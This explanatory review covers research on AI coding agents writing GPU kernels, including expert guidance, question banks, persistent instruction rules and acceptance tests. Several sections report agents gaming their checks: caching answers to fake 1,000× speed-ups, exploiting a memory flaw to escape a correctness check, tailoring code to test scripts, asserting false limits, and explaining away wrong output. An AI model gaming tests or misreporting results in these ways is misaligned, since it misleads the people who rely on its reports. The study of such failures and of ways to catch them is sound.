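Li and colleagues then ran the three leading models with level 1 alone, with levels 1 and 2, and with all three levels. Each added level made the kernels faster. Averaged over the models, the idea behind the algorithm gave the largest single gain, and for GPT-6 Astra it gave most of the total gain. A strong model that is told which calculation to do can apparently work out much of the rest.

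Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol also gained from the plan for storing values, but adding advice about the processor helped them more. This is surprising, since models can test such details by measurement and might be expected to need the least help with them. The levels of advice came in a fixed order, so the experiment doesn't show how much processor advice helps a model that has not been told the main idea. It may help little, because although computing half of a symmetric matrix saves time in the direct program too, that program still rewrites the large matrix at every step.

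In a separate run, the researchers asked each model to write its own design without seeing the expert's or writing any code. Qwen3.8-Max, a language model, scored these designs from 0 to 100 against the expert's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72 and GPT-6 Astra scored 73, but Sol's unaided kernels achieved only half of Astra's speed-up. Sol seems to have more trouble implementing a good design than producing one, so an expert might help such a model more by assisting with the implementation than by suggesting another idea.

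### What the models left out

The same judge also scored the kernels, reading the code without knowing how fast it ran. It gave credit for different methods that achieved the same purpose. With the designs, the average score over all five models rose from 57 only to 70, so a good part of what the experts had written down was missing from the code. The models came closest to the experts on the main idea (72) and fell furthest short on the use of the processor (67). These scores are one language model's opinions and follow the measured speeds only roughly. They are more useful for finding what is missing than for ranking kernels.

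In the Muon task, Claude Opus 4.8's own design and the code it wrote unaided both rewrote the large matrix at every step. Neither included the idea of combining the steps. The unaided code was still 7.22× as fast as the starting point. With the expert's design, the model combined the steps, used the symmetry of R, and wrote code 11.95× as fast as the starting point.

But the model left out the restart, although its written instructions included it and gave the reason for it. Its code combines all five steps and uses the large matrix only at the beginning and the end. This saves two more large multiplications but removes the protection against rounding errors. The kernel passed the tests, which used random numbers as inputs. Matrices from a real training run can have a very different structure, so passing these tests doesn't show that the errors would stay small in training. Someone who supplies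 a design therefore still has to check which parts the agent followed, especially those that slow the code down but keep the result accurate.

### What the comparison can and cannot price

The designs made the runs more expensive, even though the limit was 350 turns with or without them. For Claude Opus 4.8, the estimated charge for all 26 tasks rose from $632 to $820, or by about $7 per task, almost entirely because the model had more text to reread at every turn. An extra $7 is trivial for a kernel that runs all day in a data centre. The estimate leaves out the time of the people who prepared the designs, which could easily cost more than the model.

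The choice of tasks also favours expert direction. Li and colleagues picked kernels in which experts had saved work by changing the algorithm or how data moves, changes that agents tend to miss. A written design would probably help less with an ordinary kernel that needs only careful tuning.

More important, the designs came from finished kernels, so the experts had already solved each problem, tested the solution and learned which parts mattered. The 1.47× gain comes from giving a model a correct, detailed account of a known answer before it starts. An expert who faces a new kernel may only suspect where the time goes, may be wrong, and usually gives direction after the agent has spent hours on something else.

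## What kind of guidance corrects a stalled model

A stalled agent usually has working code, a profile and a record of failed attempts, but it keeps making small edits to the same design. An expert can tell it the answer ("process the tokens in chunks"), give it reference material such as a manual or a faster kernel, or ask a question that it can answer only by measuring something, such as which inputs lose the most time. After a correction, the expert can also write a rule for the agent to read in every later session, so that nobody has to correct the same mistake twice.

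An overseer who only suspects where to look can still ask the model a useful question, without already knowing the answer as the experts behind Li and colleagues' designs did.

### Why more information can fail to move a model

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) studied how language models search when they cannot rely on what they already know. Three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had 50 guesses to find the lowest point of an unknown function. They saw only the permitted range and the scores of their earlier guesses. They beat a standard search algorithm about four times in five on functions with many low points, but lost to it three times in five on problems based on physical systems, where good solutions are isolated.

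The models stayed close to their best result so far. In a separate test, the researchers supplied ten random points and asked for five more. The model's next guess was always closest to the best of the ten, even when the prompt told it to use a method that balances exploring with refining.

The same study also tested whether stating unusual input sizes in the prompt changes the GPU kernels that models write. It had no measurable effect, because the models used the same generic settings whatever the size. None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, and the set-ups were deliberately simple, but the result shows that a model can be given useful information and still write the code it would have written without it.

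### An autonomous agent with plenty of reference material

Oliaro and colleagues met the same problem with their own agent, ARSENAL. Its task was to write an attention kernel for NVIDIA's H200 processor in a single file, without NVIDIA's ready-made libraries. The kernel had to match FlashAttention-3, which experts had written for that generation of processors, in 26 configurations that differed in input size and features.

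An ordinary program ran the loop. At each step it profiled the slowest configuration and chose one of 16 optimisations to suit the bottleneck. It then gave a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.8 the chosen optimisation, extracts from manuals, hints from other libraries and lessons from earlier steps. Reference material made up 37% of the typical prompt. The model wrote one new version, and the program tested and timed it.

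After 35 steps and about 45 hours, ARSENAL's kernel reached 0.48× the speed of FlashAttention-3. The next 98 steps were all local edits of the same design, and they left the kernel at about 0.5×, a gain no larger than noise. All but one of the 133 versions gave correct output, which Oliaro and colleagues take as a sign that the search included no risky changes.

The reference material did little to change what the model did. Its own kernel made up 82% of the text it chose to read with its tools. It consulted documentation 92 times, mostly to justify leaving something alone. Its memory file recorded as definitive that one configuration had hit a register limit, although FlashAttention-3 does not hit that limit. Each new session started with this claim but not the reasoning behind it, and Oliaro and colleagues concluded that the stored lessons had done harm.

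### How KernelSeek works

KernelSeek, which Oliaro and colleagues built after ARSENAL, keeps ARSENAL's evaluation harness and drops almost everything else. One command builds a candidate kernel, compares its output with that of the starting kernel and with a high-precision calculation, and times both kernels one after the other on the same GPU. KernelSeek uses a general-purpose coding agent with the usual compiler, profiler and debugger. Nobody summarises the tools' output for the agent or tells it which optimisation to try next.

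The software also enforces the goal, a condition on the harness's results such as "at least as fast as the starting kernel in every scenario". Whenever the agent tries to finish, a small program called a stop hook checks the condition and, if any part is unmet, sends the agent back to work with a list of what is missing. This happened 59 times in the archived Claude Code sessions. The condition has to cover every scenario, because otherwise an agent can raise the average by improving the cases it already handles well. The check should also be a calculation where possible. When Oliaro and colleagues let a language model judge whether the agent had met the goal, the model accepted a premature claim.

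A person with systems expertise steered the agent but wrote no kernel code. The records show five moments at which this expert stepped in:

- at the start, to settle what the kernel had to cover;
- at a plateau;
- when the agent claimed to have finished or reached a limit;
- after a suspiciously large gain;
- when the output was wrong and the agent explained the error away.

Between messages the agent worked alone, making about 71 tool calls for each one. Most messages were only a sentence or two long. Oliaro and colleagues sort the questions, together with corrections phrased as questions, into eight kinds:

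| Kind of question | Messages | What the expert wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement check | 13 | Is the gain real, or is it noise or an unfair comparison? |
| Comparison with a bound | 10 | Why is the claimed limit below what another kernel or an estimate suggests is possible? |
| Test coverage | 7 | Do the scenarios match the way people use the kernel? |
| Sorting the gaps | 7 | Which cases pull down the average, and what do they have in common? |
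| Working method | 6 | Has the agent already tried this, and why did it fail? |
| Challenge to a limit | 5 | Does the limit come from the hardware or from the agent's design? |
| Options | 5 | Which other approaches are open? |
| Hypothesis check | 3 | Has the agent confirmed the cause before starting on a fix? |

Oliaro and colleagues say that a good question suggests where the remaining gap might be, leaves out the remedy, and calls for a number the agent can get with its existing tools. Florath's questions in 2023 did not meet the last condition, because he asked ChatGPT-4 for its opinion on whether two versions of a function did the same thing.

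### The comparison with ARSENAL

In June 2026, during its first session on the H200, KernelSeek used ARSENAL's evaluator, with the same 26 configurations, machine and correctness test. The two runs took place on overlapping days.

| | ARSENAL | KernelSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from a person | none | 40, including 17 questions |
| Time to best result | 44.7 hours | 68.0 hours, of which 41.3 active |
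| Geometric mean speed relative to FlashAttention-3 | about 0.5× | 1.13× |
| Slowest configuration | 0.24× | 0.87× |
| Configurations at least as fast as FlashAttention-3 | 0 of 26 | 22 of 26 |

KernelSeek started at 0.009× because its kernel initially sent many of the configurations to a slow general-purpose routine. It reached 0.96× after 21 hours, 1.02× after 66 and 1.13× after 68. Across all its sessions, the agent ran the profiler 429 times, and its own kernels made up only 26% of the text it read from tools.

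The finished H200 kernel was correct in all 182 scenarios of a wider test and averaged 1.16× the speed of FlashAttention-3. A second kernel, for NVIDIA's newer B200 processor, averaged 1.46× the speed of FlashAttention-4 over the 124 scenarios that both could run. The averages fall to 1.10× and 1.07× when the comparison is with the fastest kernel available for each scenario, including NVIDIA's cuDNN.

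### Three questions that changed the search

Attention splits its work into parallel "heads", and a kernel may need different code for different head sizes. When the kernel's average speed was 0.44× that of FlashAttention-3, the agent planned to keep tuning the code for size 128. The expert asked which configurations were bringing down the average. The agent printed a table, which showed that sizes 96, 192 and 256 still used the slow general-purpose routine, at about 0.01× the speed of FlashAttention-3. It replaced that routine for those sizes, and the average rose to 0.96× in four hours.

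The average rose so far because a geometric mean is sensitive to very low values. If 26 configurations are otherwise at 1×, a single one at 0.01× lowers the mean to about 0.84×, and four lower it to 0.49×, which tuning at size 128 could not have made up for.

At 1.02×, the agent reported that it could go no faster under the rules of the test. The expert asked why FlashAttention-3 was faster under the same rules. This time the agent profiled the CPU code that launches the kernel. Before every call, this code spent 2 to 5 microseconds filling a block of memory with values. Removing that step raised the average to 1.13×, and raised configurations that divide a long text among several parts of the GPU from 0.87× to 0.97×.

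A few microseconds matter because many of these calls are short. In the later 182-scenario test, FlashAttention-3 took only 40 to 60 microseconds for many of the calls that generate one new token, so a fixed cost of 5 microseconds would add about a tenth to their running time. None of ARSENAL's diagnostic tools covered anything outside the kernel.

For head size 256 the kernel ran at 0.84×, and the agent blamed a shortage of registers. A language model judge had accepted this explanation twice, but the expert asked whether the limit was real. A profile showed the GPU's matrix units busy only 44% of the time while threads waited for data. The agent tried three workarounds. The first ran at 0.72×, the second made the program hang, and the third repeated too much arithmetic. Rewriting how the groups of threads work together then raised the speed to about 0.95×, and the agent noted that its earlier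 conclusion had been wrong.

The agent's explanation identified a real constraint but underestimated how fast the kernel could run. The final kernel was still slightly slower than FlashAttention-3 at this size (0.94×), and Oliaro and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to registers.

### What the expert typed

Between 17 June and 7 August 2026, the expert sent 162 messages over 16 sessions, in which the agent made about 11,500 tool calls. One author labelled each message by its main purpose. There were 58 directives (36%), 44 questions (27%), 30 approvals (19%), 19 corrections (12%) and 11 goals (7%). In total, 63 messages (39%) were phrased as questions, including 12 of the corrections.

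The expert gave more instructions than questions. Oliaro and colleagues report that instructions and approvals kept the agent working, but that it changed direction after questions. They say every large gain followed a question that sent the agent to a different part of the system or rejected a claimed limit, and none followed a message that supplied information. They document six such turning points from the archived sessions.

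In one of the six, the expert's insistence may have helped as much as the question. The agent treated a kernel for low-precision numbers as finished when it was still far slower than FlashAttention-3. The expert asked why, then told it that the case was not rare and that it should keep going until it reached parity. Two configurations rose from 0.20× to 0.66× and from 0.34× to 0.77×. The agent asserted a limit of some kind 126 times in the Claude Code sessions, so refusing to let it stop may account for much of what the questions achieved.

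### How far the comparison can be trusted

The comparison uses a single run of each system. KernelSeek also had a head start, because it had built a kernel for 40 related scenarios in the two days before the comparison. ARSENAL ran in Claude Code, while KernelSeek's run used Cursor, another coding tool, which does not record token use. One author labelled all the messages after the kernels were finished, so the eight kinds of question may fit these sessions better than others. Oliaro and colleagues acknowledge all these limitations.

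The two systems also differ in ways unrelated to questions. ARSENAL's model started afresh at every step with a menu of optimisations, while KernelSeek's agent worked in long sessions and could restructure the kernel freely. ARSENAL accepted a new version only if its slowest configuration improved, which discouraged redesigns that were slower at first. Nobody tested an agent with the same freedom and harness but no expert, and it might have done much better than ARSENAL.

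Other autonomous agents have done better on similar work. NVIDIA's AVO beat FlashAttention-4 without human help, although it had that kernel's source code to study. In the FlashInfer contest, Kamahori and colleagues mostly steered their assisted entries with single sentences. Some named a technique, such as "try warp specialization", and others only pointed to a counter in the profile. Their autonomous entry for the prefill and decode kernels still placed higher than the assisted one. The two tracks had different competitors, so the placings don't show that steering made the kernels worse, but an agent evidently could place that high without it.

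Some evidence also comes from within a single run. Oliaro and colleagues used their agent in an evolutionary search for a B200 kernel. The kernel rose from 0.29× to 0.78× of FlashAttention-4's speed in four rounds, then stalled. When someone asked where the time was going, the agent profiled the whole call and found a copying step that took about 38 microseconds. Removing that step made the kernel about as fast as FlashAttention-4. The archived sessions do not include this exchange, and a fifth round might have found the same problem, but the exchange fits the pattern of the second turning point.

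### Whether written questions could replace the expert

The expert asked many of the same questions repeatedly, so Oliaro and colleagues collected them in a bank of questions that an agent can ask itself. The first version had 48 questions, of which 21 referred to the FlashAttention kernel used for comparison and 13 to the structure of attention. For the published version, they reworded or moved those questions and added others based on public accounts of how engineers had tuned earlier kernels. Its 101 questions start with general ones, such as whether the time is going into the kernel or into launching it, and progress to details of particular processors.

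No experiment has yet tested whether the question bank can replace the expert. Seventy-two of its questions come only from the public accounts and have never been used to steer an agent. Oliaro and colleagues propose a test on one of the B200 kernel's remaining weak spots, with the same model and budget in four conditions: the fully equipped loop, a free agent with the harness alone, the same agent with the question bank, and the same agent with a human questioner. Comparing the second and fourth conditions would also show how much the human questions add.

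Two studies suggest that a model gains little from advice it writes for itself. In *Effect of Abstractions and Prompting Strategies on LLM-Guided High-Performance Optimizations*, Klepl, Brabec and Kruliš (2026) had GPT-5.1 optimise 26 small numerical programs. When the model wrote several plans and then carried out the best one, its code was no faster than when it was simply asked to optimise. *PerfCoder* (2025) reports that two large Qwen models reached speed-ups of 1.32× and 1.38× when following strategies they had written themselves, less than when they optimised the code directly. Neither result shows whether the question bank would help, because its questions prompt the agent to take measurements, which provide new evidence that a plan written beforehand does not.

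### When stating the answer helps

The same two studies found that outside advice does help. GPT-5.1 wrote faster code than it did after a bare request when Klepl and colleagues gave it four general hints: rearrange loops and data to suit the cache, store intermediate results in small buffers, reduce the arithmetic, and use several cores. In *PerfCoder*, a small model trained to propose optimisations wrote strategies for a model about twenty times its size, which then achieved a 3.03× speed-up. Li and colleagues' expert designs made the leading models' kernels about 1.5 times as fast.

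Oliaro and colleagues found no large gain that followed supplied information, but this does not contradict these results. The expert who steered KernelSeek never offered a programming technique that the agent lacked, so the record cannot show what offering one would have achieved. The techniques behind FlashAttention-3 are also published, and the agent used many of them without prompting from the expert. It stalled because it looked in the wrong place or stopped too soon, and a question can correct both.

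Li and colleagues chose tasks in which the model was more likely to lack the idea itself, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the Muon task. A question such as "does every step need the large matrix?" might have been enough on that task, but nobody tried it. The timing also differed, since KernelSeek's expert mostly reacted to work the agent had already done.

Some of the questions also gave the agent information. Of the 63 messages phrased as questions, 32 mention the existing FlashAttention kernel. When the expert asks why that kernel can go faster, the agent learns that its claimed limit is false. Similarly, in Hume's hiring test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a way past a supposed limit after he told it what score was possible. Oliaro and colleagues say that a calculated hardware bound could serve the same purpose, but they have not yet run KernelSeek on a problem without a strong existing solution. Although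 the questions were short, their expert needed enough systems knowledge to choose the right measurement at the right moment.

*AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks* (2026) argues, contrary to Oliaro and colleagues, that what agents lack is usable information. When a compiler cannot optimise a piece of code, its message is often too vague to act on. The paper proposes messages that explain why the optimisation failed, and where and how to fix it. Such a message comes close to stating the answer and is far more specific than the manuals and extracts in ARSENAL's prompts. On both views, general material does little for an agent that doesn't know what to look for.

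On this evidence, an expert who has a tested design that the model is unlikely to find should supply it. An expert with only a suspicion does better to ask a question, because checking a mistaken suggestion takes one measurement when it is posed as a question but can occupy an agent for hours when it is given as an instruction. At head size 256, three plausible remedies failed before the rewrite succeeded, so an expert who prescribed any of the three would have been wrong. No study has yet compared an answer, a reference and a question on the same stalled run.

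### A correction that became a rule

A question or an answer helps in one session, but the next session may repeat the mistake. In *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*, Andrikopoulos (2026) describes how he turned one correction into a lasting rule. A systems engineer with thirty years' experience, he had reserved some processor cores in a personal Linux project for work that must not be delayed. An AI assistant recommended reading and writing files through io_uring, a Linux feature with a reputation for speed because a program can submit a request and continue without waiting.

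The recommendation did not cover files that don't support this way of working. Linux passes requests for those files to helper threads, which it may run on the reserved cores. As a result, the feature disturbed the time-critical work it was chosen to protect.

Andrikopoulos corrected the code and then added a rule to the instruction file that his assistant reads for such projects. Under this rule, the assistant must never choose a mechanism by reputation. It must state which memory, locks and cores the mechanism uses, then ask under what configuration the choice would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. He reports that this kind of mistake has not recurred in his work.

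He follows the same steps after every significant error:

1. Correct the immediate problem.
2. Describe the type of error broadly enough that a rule would prevent at least two different future mistakes, without becoming a platitude.
3. Write the rule as an instruction, with its reason and, if the error came from an unchecked assumption, a check.
4. Look for an existing rule on the subject and strengthen it instead of adding a second one.
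5. Record the date and the incident.

The engineer's rule carries over to other choices because it contains a question to investigate, much like an entry in KernelSeek's bank. "Avoid io_uring" would have been too narrow, and wrong for the many programs in which io_uring works well. But this is one engineer's report on his own projects. He doesn't say how often the situation came up again or compare these sessions with ones that lacked the rule.

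### When a lasting rule does harm

Controlled studies of written guidance give mixed results, and none of them concerns performance work. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested procedures drawn from past failures on 31 program-verification tasks, where an agent must prove that code does what it should. The procedures did not improve results significantly more than a plain statement of the requirements or the same amount of generic advice. With one attempt per task, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) found that the same guidance could help, do nothing or do harm, depending on how many steps the agent had. Guidance tuned for one model did not carry over reliably to another.

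A rule can also stay in place after the facts behind it have changed. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files specified one convention while all the existing code used another. They had Claude Code and Codex, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, add a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

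Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a file or web page cannot take control of them. Adding one sentence that told the agent to follow the existing code when the two disagree raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

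Performance advice probably goes out of date faster than coding conventions, because it depends on the processor, the workload and the library version. Xu and Wu's sentence would not help much with performance, because the existing code may be the slow version the agent is supposed to replace. ARSENAL's note about the register limit was wrong from the start, but the agent still treated it as settled in later sessions. Recording the measurement and the machine beside each rule would at least let the agent repeat the test in a later session.

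Andrikopoulos recommends replacing a written rule with an automatic check wherever a computer can test the point. Other rules need regular review, but counting how often each one comes up can be misleading, because a rule that always prevents its mistake never comes up. To test a rule, he proposes giving fresh agents a task designed to provoke the mistake, with and without the rule. In his first trials, a single rule taken from real failures enabled agents to complete a type of task that had failed consistently. He saw no effect on a set of tasks written to match the existing rules.

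## Whether measurements alone can decide what to accept

An acceptance rule is the set of checks that a changed program must pass before it replaces the current version. NVIDIA's AVO relied on one for seven days with no person involved. If a rule caught every bad change, an expert's approval would only add delay. But the rules in use sometimes accept a program that is no faster, or one that is faster in the test but fails in real use.

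### A rule with five gates

Shui and colleagues set out in detail the rule they used in the FlashInfer contest. A candidate kernel had to pass five gates:

1. It compiles in the same software environment as the official evaluation.
2. It gives correct output on two or three representative workloads.
3. It runs faster on those workloads than the current best version, which the harness times again in the same round.
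4. It gives correct output on every workload in the task.
5. The whole distribution of running times improves.

At the third gate, the harness times the old version again because a machine's speed drifts, and a time recorded yesterday can make today's candidate look better or worse than it is. The last two gates stop candidates that do well only on the few selected workloads. In the MoE task, for example, sending more input sizes through a specialised routine made some workloads faster but the full set slower, so the team dropped the change. A full run that stopped partway did not count as evidence.

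### What an average can hide

The main target was the average time, although the fifth gate sounds as if every workload has to get faster. The team used individual workloads, the median and the 95th percentile (the time that 95% of workloads stay within) as secondary checks. The chunked prefill kernel made 90 of the 100 workloads faster. The program kept an older routine for 15 very small inputs on which the new code was slower in tests.

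An average can fall while one workload becomes much slower. Suppose 100 workloads take 10 milliseconds each, and a change cuts 99 of them to 9 milliseconds but raises the last to 60. The average falls from 10 to 9.51 milliseconds and the 95th percentile falls to 9, so both measures improve even though one workload takes six times as long. A limit on each workload's time would catch this. Whether the change is still worth having depends on who runs that workload and how long they can wait, which the timings don't show.

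ARSENAL, the autonomous agent from Oliaro and colleagues, judged each kernel only by its slowest configuration. This rule protected worst-case performance, but it did not count gains in the other 25 configurations and it depended on a single noisy measurement.

### How noise passes a threshold

ARSENAL accepted a correct kernel if its result for the slowest configuration beat the record by more than 3%, a margin meant to allow for noise. The last kernel it accepted, at step 112, was byte-for-byte identical to a candidate from step 104. The program had timed that code 54 more times, and one of the timings exceeded the margin.

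A calculation with assumed numbers shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the timings of an unchanged program follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5%. A 3% margin is then two standard deviations, and a single timing exceeds it by chance about 2.3% of the time. If the timings are independent, the chance that at least one of 54 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.023)⁵⁴ ≈ 0.71

or about 71%. The true odds for ARSENAL may have been higher. In later tests on a newer processor, Oliaro and colleagues found noise of about ±1.5% when they repeated a run on one GPU, but ±5% when they spread the work over four, as ARSENAL did.

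Timing the old version in the same round removes drift that affects both programs, but it also adds the old version's random noise. If each timing varies by 1.5%, their difference varies by about 2.1%. An unchanged program then passes 7.9% of the time and will almost certainly pass at least once in 54 tries.

More measurement fixes most of this. The table goes back to the simpler case, in which only the candidate's timing is noisy:

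| Rule | Unchanged program passes one test | It passes at least one of 54 | A real 5% gain passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One timing above 3% | 2.3% | 71% | 91% |
| One timing above 3%, then a fresh one also above 3% | 0.05% | 2.8% | 83% |
| Average of four timings above 3% | 0.003% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

The second rule adds little work, because on average only about one of the 54 timings would need confirming. The confirming run has to be new, since the first timing was selected for being unusually good. The harness should also record the timing from the confirming run instead of the first one. Otherwise the next real improvement has to beat a time that was partly luck.

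Comparing the two files would have prevented ARSENAL's mistake, but not the same mistake with a harmless rewrite that runs at the same speed.

Noise can also make a rule too strict. Under the same assumptions, if a change leaves the speed of 100 workloads unchanged, there is a 90% chance that at least one will appear more than 3% slower. A rule that allows no workload to slow down would therefore reject most harmless changes unless the harness timed the workloads that appeared slower again.

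KernelSeek's final tests were more careful. For each scenario, the harness made 20 warm-up calls, took 120 timings with the GPU's cache cleared before each, and used the median. Four separate batches of tests on the H200 agreed to within 0.3% on every overall average. During development, however, the expert asked whether some gains were real, because the agent had judged them by the noise level of an earlier run. The agent measured again on an idle GPU and withdrew two of its claims. A program could have triggered that second measurement. But repeating a measurement does not reveal the errors that Mytkowicz and colleagues found, which produce the same misleading result on every run.

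### Speed-ups of more than 1,000×

An agent can also produce a false speed-up by exploiting a flaw in the harness. Luo and colleagues saw gains of more than 1,000× in early runs on the MoE kernel. The harness timed a kernel by calling it many times with the same input at the same memory location. The agent's program calculated the answer once, stored it under that location, and returned it on every later call. The stored answer was correct, so it passed the checks, but the harness was timing a look-up instead of the calculation. In real use each call has new data, so a stored answer would be useless or wrong.

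The size of the gain made the team suspicious. They measured speed against a plain version of the kernel in PyTorch, a standard AI library. FlashInfer's own expert-tuned MoE kernel was 47 times as fast as that version, so a 1,000× kernel would have been more than 21 times as fast as FlashInfer's.

The size of a speed-up alone doesn't show whether it is real, though. For the indexer, which has to select 2,048 tokens, the same team reports a valid speed-up of 1,101× over PyTorch and about 21× over FlashInfer. This gain has a good explanation, because the new kernel skips unnecessary scoring that the PyTorch version still does. A text of 2,048 tokens or fewer needs no ranking, since all of its tokens have to be selected. In 69 of the 128 workloads, every text was that short. Someone who wants to know whether a huge gain is real has to ask what work the new program avoids, and whether it could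 avoid the same work in real use.

Sakana AI, a company that develops AI systems, announced performance results in February 2025 before finding an error in them. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write GPU kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch's own kernels, and reports that a reader on Twitter examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated. After outsiders tried and failed to verify the speed-ups, Sakana AI issued a correction admitting that its system had sometimes used a memory flaw in the test software to escape the correctness check, as *Hackster* reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

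The company's researchers then looked for similar flaws in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel tasks. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13×. The average fell to 1.49× when they left out the flawed tasks. Some of the false gains were 50× to 120×.

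Agents could get these gains through flaws in the tasks, without breaching any security. Some tasks included calculations that didn't affect the result, so a kernel could skip them. In others, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could be larger than the outputs, or the output hardly changed when the input did. Each task also used only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass without working on any other. Agents that tailor code to the test script, as some did in SWE-fficiency, exploit the same kind of weakness.

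These cases came to light because the numbers were absurd or because outsiders could read the code. A false speed-up of 1.2× would not look absurd or prompt outsiders to check the code, and nobody knows how common such small false speed-ups are. Comparing results with a calculated hardware limit would catch some of them, but a result that beats the limit is only a reason to look more closely, because legitimate programs in Zhang and colleagues' tests beat such limits by using a different method.

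### Inputs that the tests miss

Code that is correct on the test inputs may fail on others. The fast indexer that Shui and colleagues entered in the contest passed their harness, which tried three random inputs for each workload. After they submitted it, the contest's own check found wrong output on two of the 128 workloads. When the team ran each of those workloads on 200 more inputs, one gave no errors and the other gave three.

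The errors occurred when the scores on either side of the cut-off were almost equal, so that tiny rounding differences could swap a token that belonged in the selection for one that didn't. If the kernel fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the formula used for the 54 timings, but here repetition helps the checker. If each trial has a 3/200 chance of exposing the fault, three trials find it only 4.4% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 200 trials. An older version of the kernel passed 1,206 trials on the two workloads.

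Running 200 inputs on every workload for every candidate would have made the search too slow and expensive. The team now runs the long test only on workloads that look suspicious or matter most, and somebody has to decide which those are.

Whole features can be missing from the tests too. KernelSeek's kernel was correct in all 40 of its scenarios, and the agent considered it finished. The expert asked whether the scenarios covered the ways real programs call the kernel. The agent then added the operation's full set of tests, and the kernel passed 52 of 58. Two features had been returning badly wrong output without any error message. After six repairs, the kernel passed all 58 tests.

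Test data can also be tidier than real data. An attention kernel reads information about earlier words from blocks of memory called pages, and KernelSeek's harness supplied those pages in consecutive order. One fast routine in the B200 kernel relies on that order. With it switched off, the kernel's speed in two long-text scenarios fell from 1.01 and 0.90 times that of FlashAttention-4 to 0.77 and 0.78 times. Pages may be scattered on a busy server, so the lower figures could be closer to what users would get.

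### From the test bench to production

*FastKernels* (May 2026) measured how often kernels that pass good isolated tests also work in complete AI models. Its tests used input sizes and formats recorded from real runs of eleven models. Those runs made 12.4 million calls covering about 87,700 distinct cases, of which the harness tested 582. Five agents wrote replacement kernels. The researchers kept those that were correct in every tested case and at least as fast on average as the production versions, then put each agent's kernels into the models.

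Only 22 of the 110 combinations of kernel set and model ran correctly without changes, and tests of single kernels had revealed none of the problems. Of the kernel failures with an identified cause, 86% occurred because the kernel did not work with the production software's compiler or crashed on input sizes that the tests had never produced. Some sets caused no crash but ruined the output, and one image model produced only textures.

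Some kernels that worked separately also failed when combined. The agents had written 71 successful kernels for whole layers of a model, which call smaller kernels. When the same agent had also written the smaller kernels, 26 of the 71 (37%) gave wrong results. Others still worked but lost speed. For example, the speedup for one large component of YOLOv10 fell from 30.3× to 7.2×.

Better measurement reduced this problem without experts judging the code. The researchers had the agents write the larger kernels again, building on the smaller ones that had already passed. The number of correct layer kernels rose to 80, from the 45 that had stayed correct in combination before.

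The complete models also needed a new test of correctness, because two runs of the same unmodified model can give slightly different output. The researchers ran the original twice and measured how far the outputs differed. A replacement got full marks for each output whose difference from the original was within the 95th percentile of those differences, just as a noise margin allows for normal variation in timing.

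### Memory, energy and upkeep

The five gates that Shui and colleagues list check only correctness or time. A kernel could use twice the memory, draw more power or become impossible to maintain and still pass all five. These drawbacks may be minor, but the result would not show them.

For some long inputs, KernelSeek's B200 kernel copies the scattered pages into one continuous block and then runs its fastest routine on the copy. Copying adds less than 1% to the data that the attention calculation already moves, so it hardly affects the timing. But the copy takes up memory that a busy server may need for other users' requests, and the speed score does not measure memory use.

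Maintainability is harder to put into a rule. The two KernelSeek kernels have about 3,600 and 10,200 lines of code. Baidu's decode kernel has four separate routines for different batch sizes, because no single routine was best for all of them. A future engineer may have to understand each routine, retest it on the next processor, and repair it. A harness can limit the number of lines, but a program's length doesn't determine how clear it is.

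Memory and energy are easier, since a harness can measure both and reject any candidate that exceeds a limit, though someone still has to choose the limit.

### Turning each flaw into a check

Supporters of automatic acceptance can fairly reply that, in most of these cases, once someone has found a flaw, a program can check every later candidate for it. A confirmation run catches lucky timings, fresh inputs at new memory locations catch the stored answer, and a test in the complete model catches kernels that fail in production. Fatigue doesn't affect these checks, and they take little work compared with reading thousands of versions by hand.

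Researchers have applied this approach to Sakana AI's results. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took kernels for comparison from the company's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, an automatic review started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct, and moved on to the next fastest if it judged that the kernel cheated or only called PyTorch's own routines.

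Lange and colleagues built a new test set that varies the inputs and starting values and times the kernels in more than one way. They also trained prompts for three language-model checkers, which look for faults in compilation, memory access and numerical results. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, the checkers were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which kernels to test first, which is how the team used the checkers, but not to make a final decision. In a search that produces thousands of kernels, a checker that misses even one faulty kernel in five would let many through. These results come from 2025 models, and current ones may well do better.

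A model can also find new flaws. In *FastKernels*, Claude Code's kernel sets ran correctly without changes in 3 of 22 trials. KDA, which had extra planning and a GPT reviewer, succeeded in 10 of 22, still less than half. The review may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that a second model can find faults the first one missed.

A check also works better when the software enforces it. Luo and colleagues put their new rule in every agent's first prompt. The rule forbids storing answers by input location and other shortcuts that depend on the test samples, and it requires agents to report a kernel's speed with the cache both empty and full if the kernel uses a legitimate cache. An agent can ignore this instruction, but a harness that changed the data on every run would prevent it from reusing old answers. Since nobody reviewed the kernel code, the team relied on the agents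 to follow the rule and on noticing strange results.

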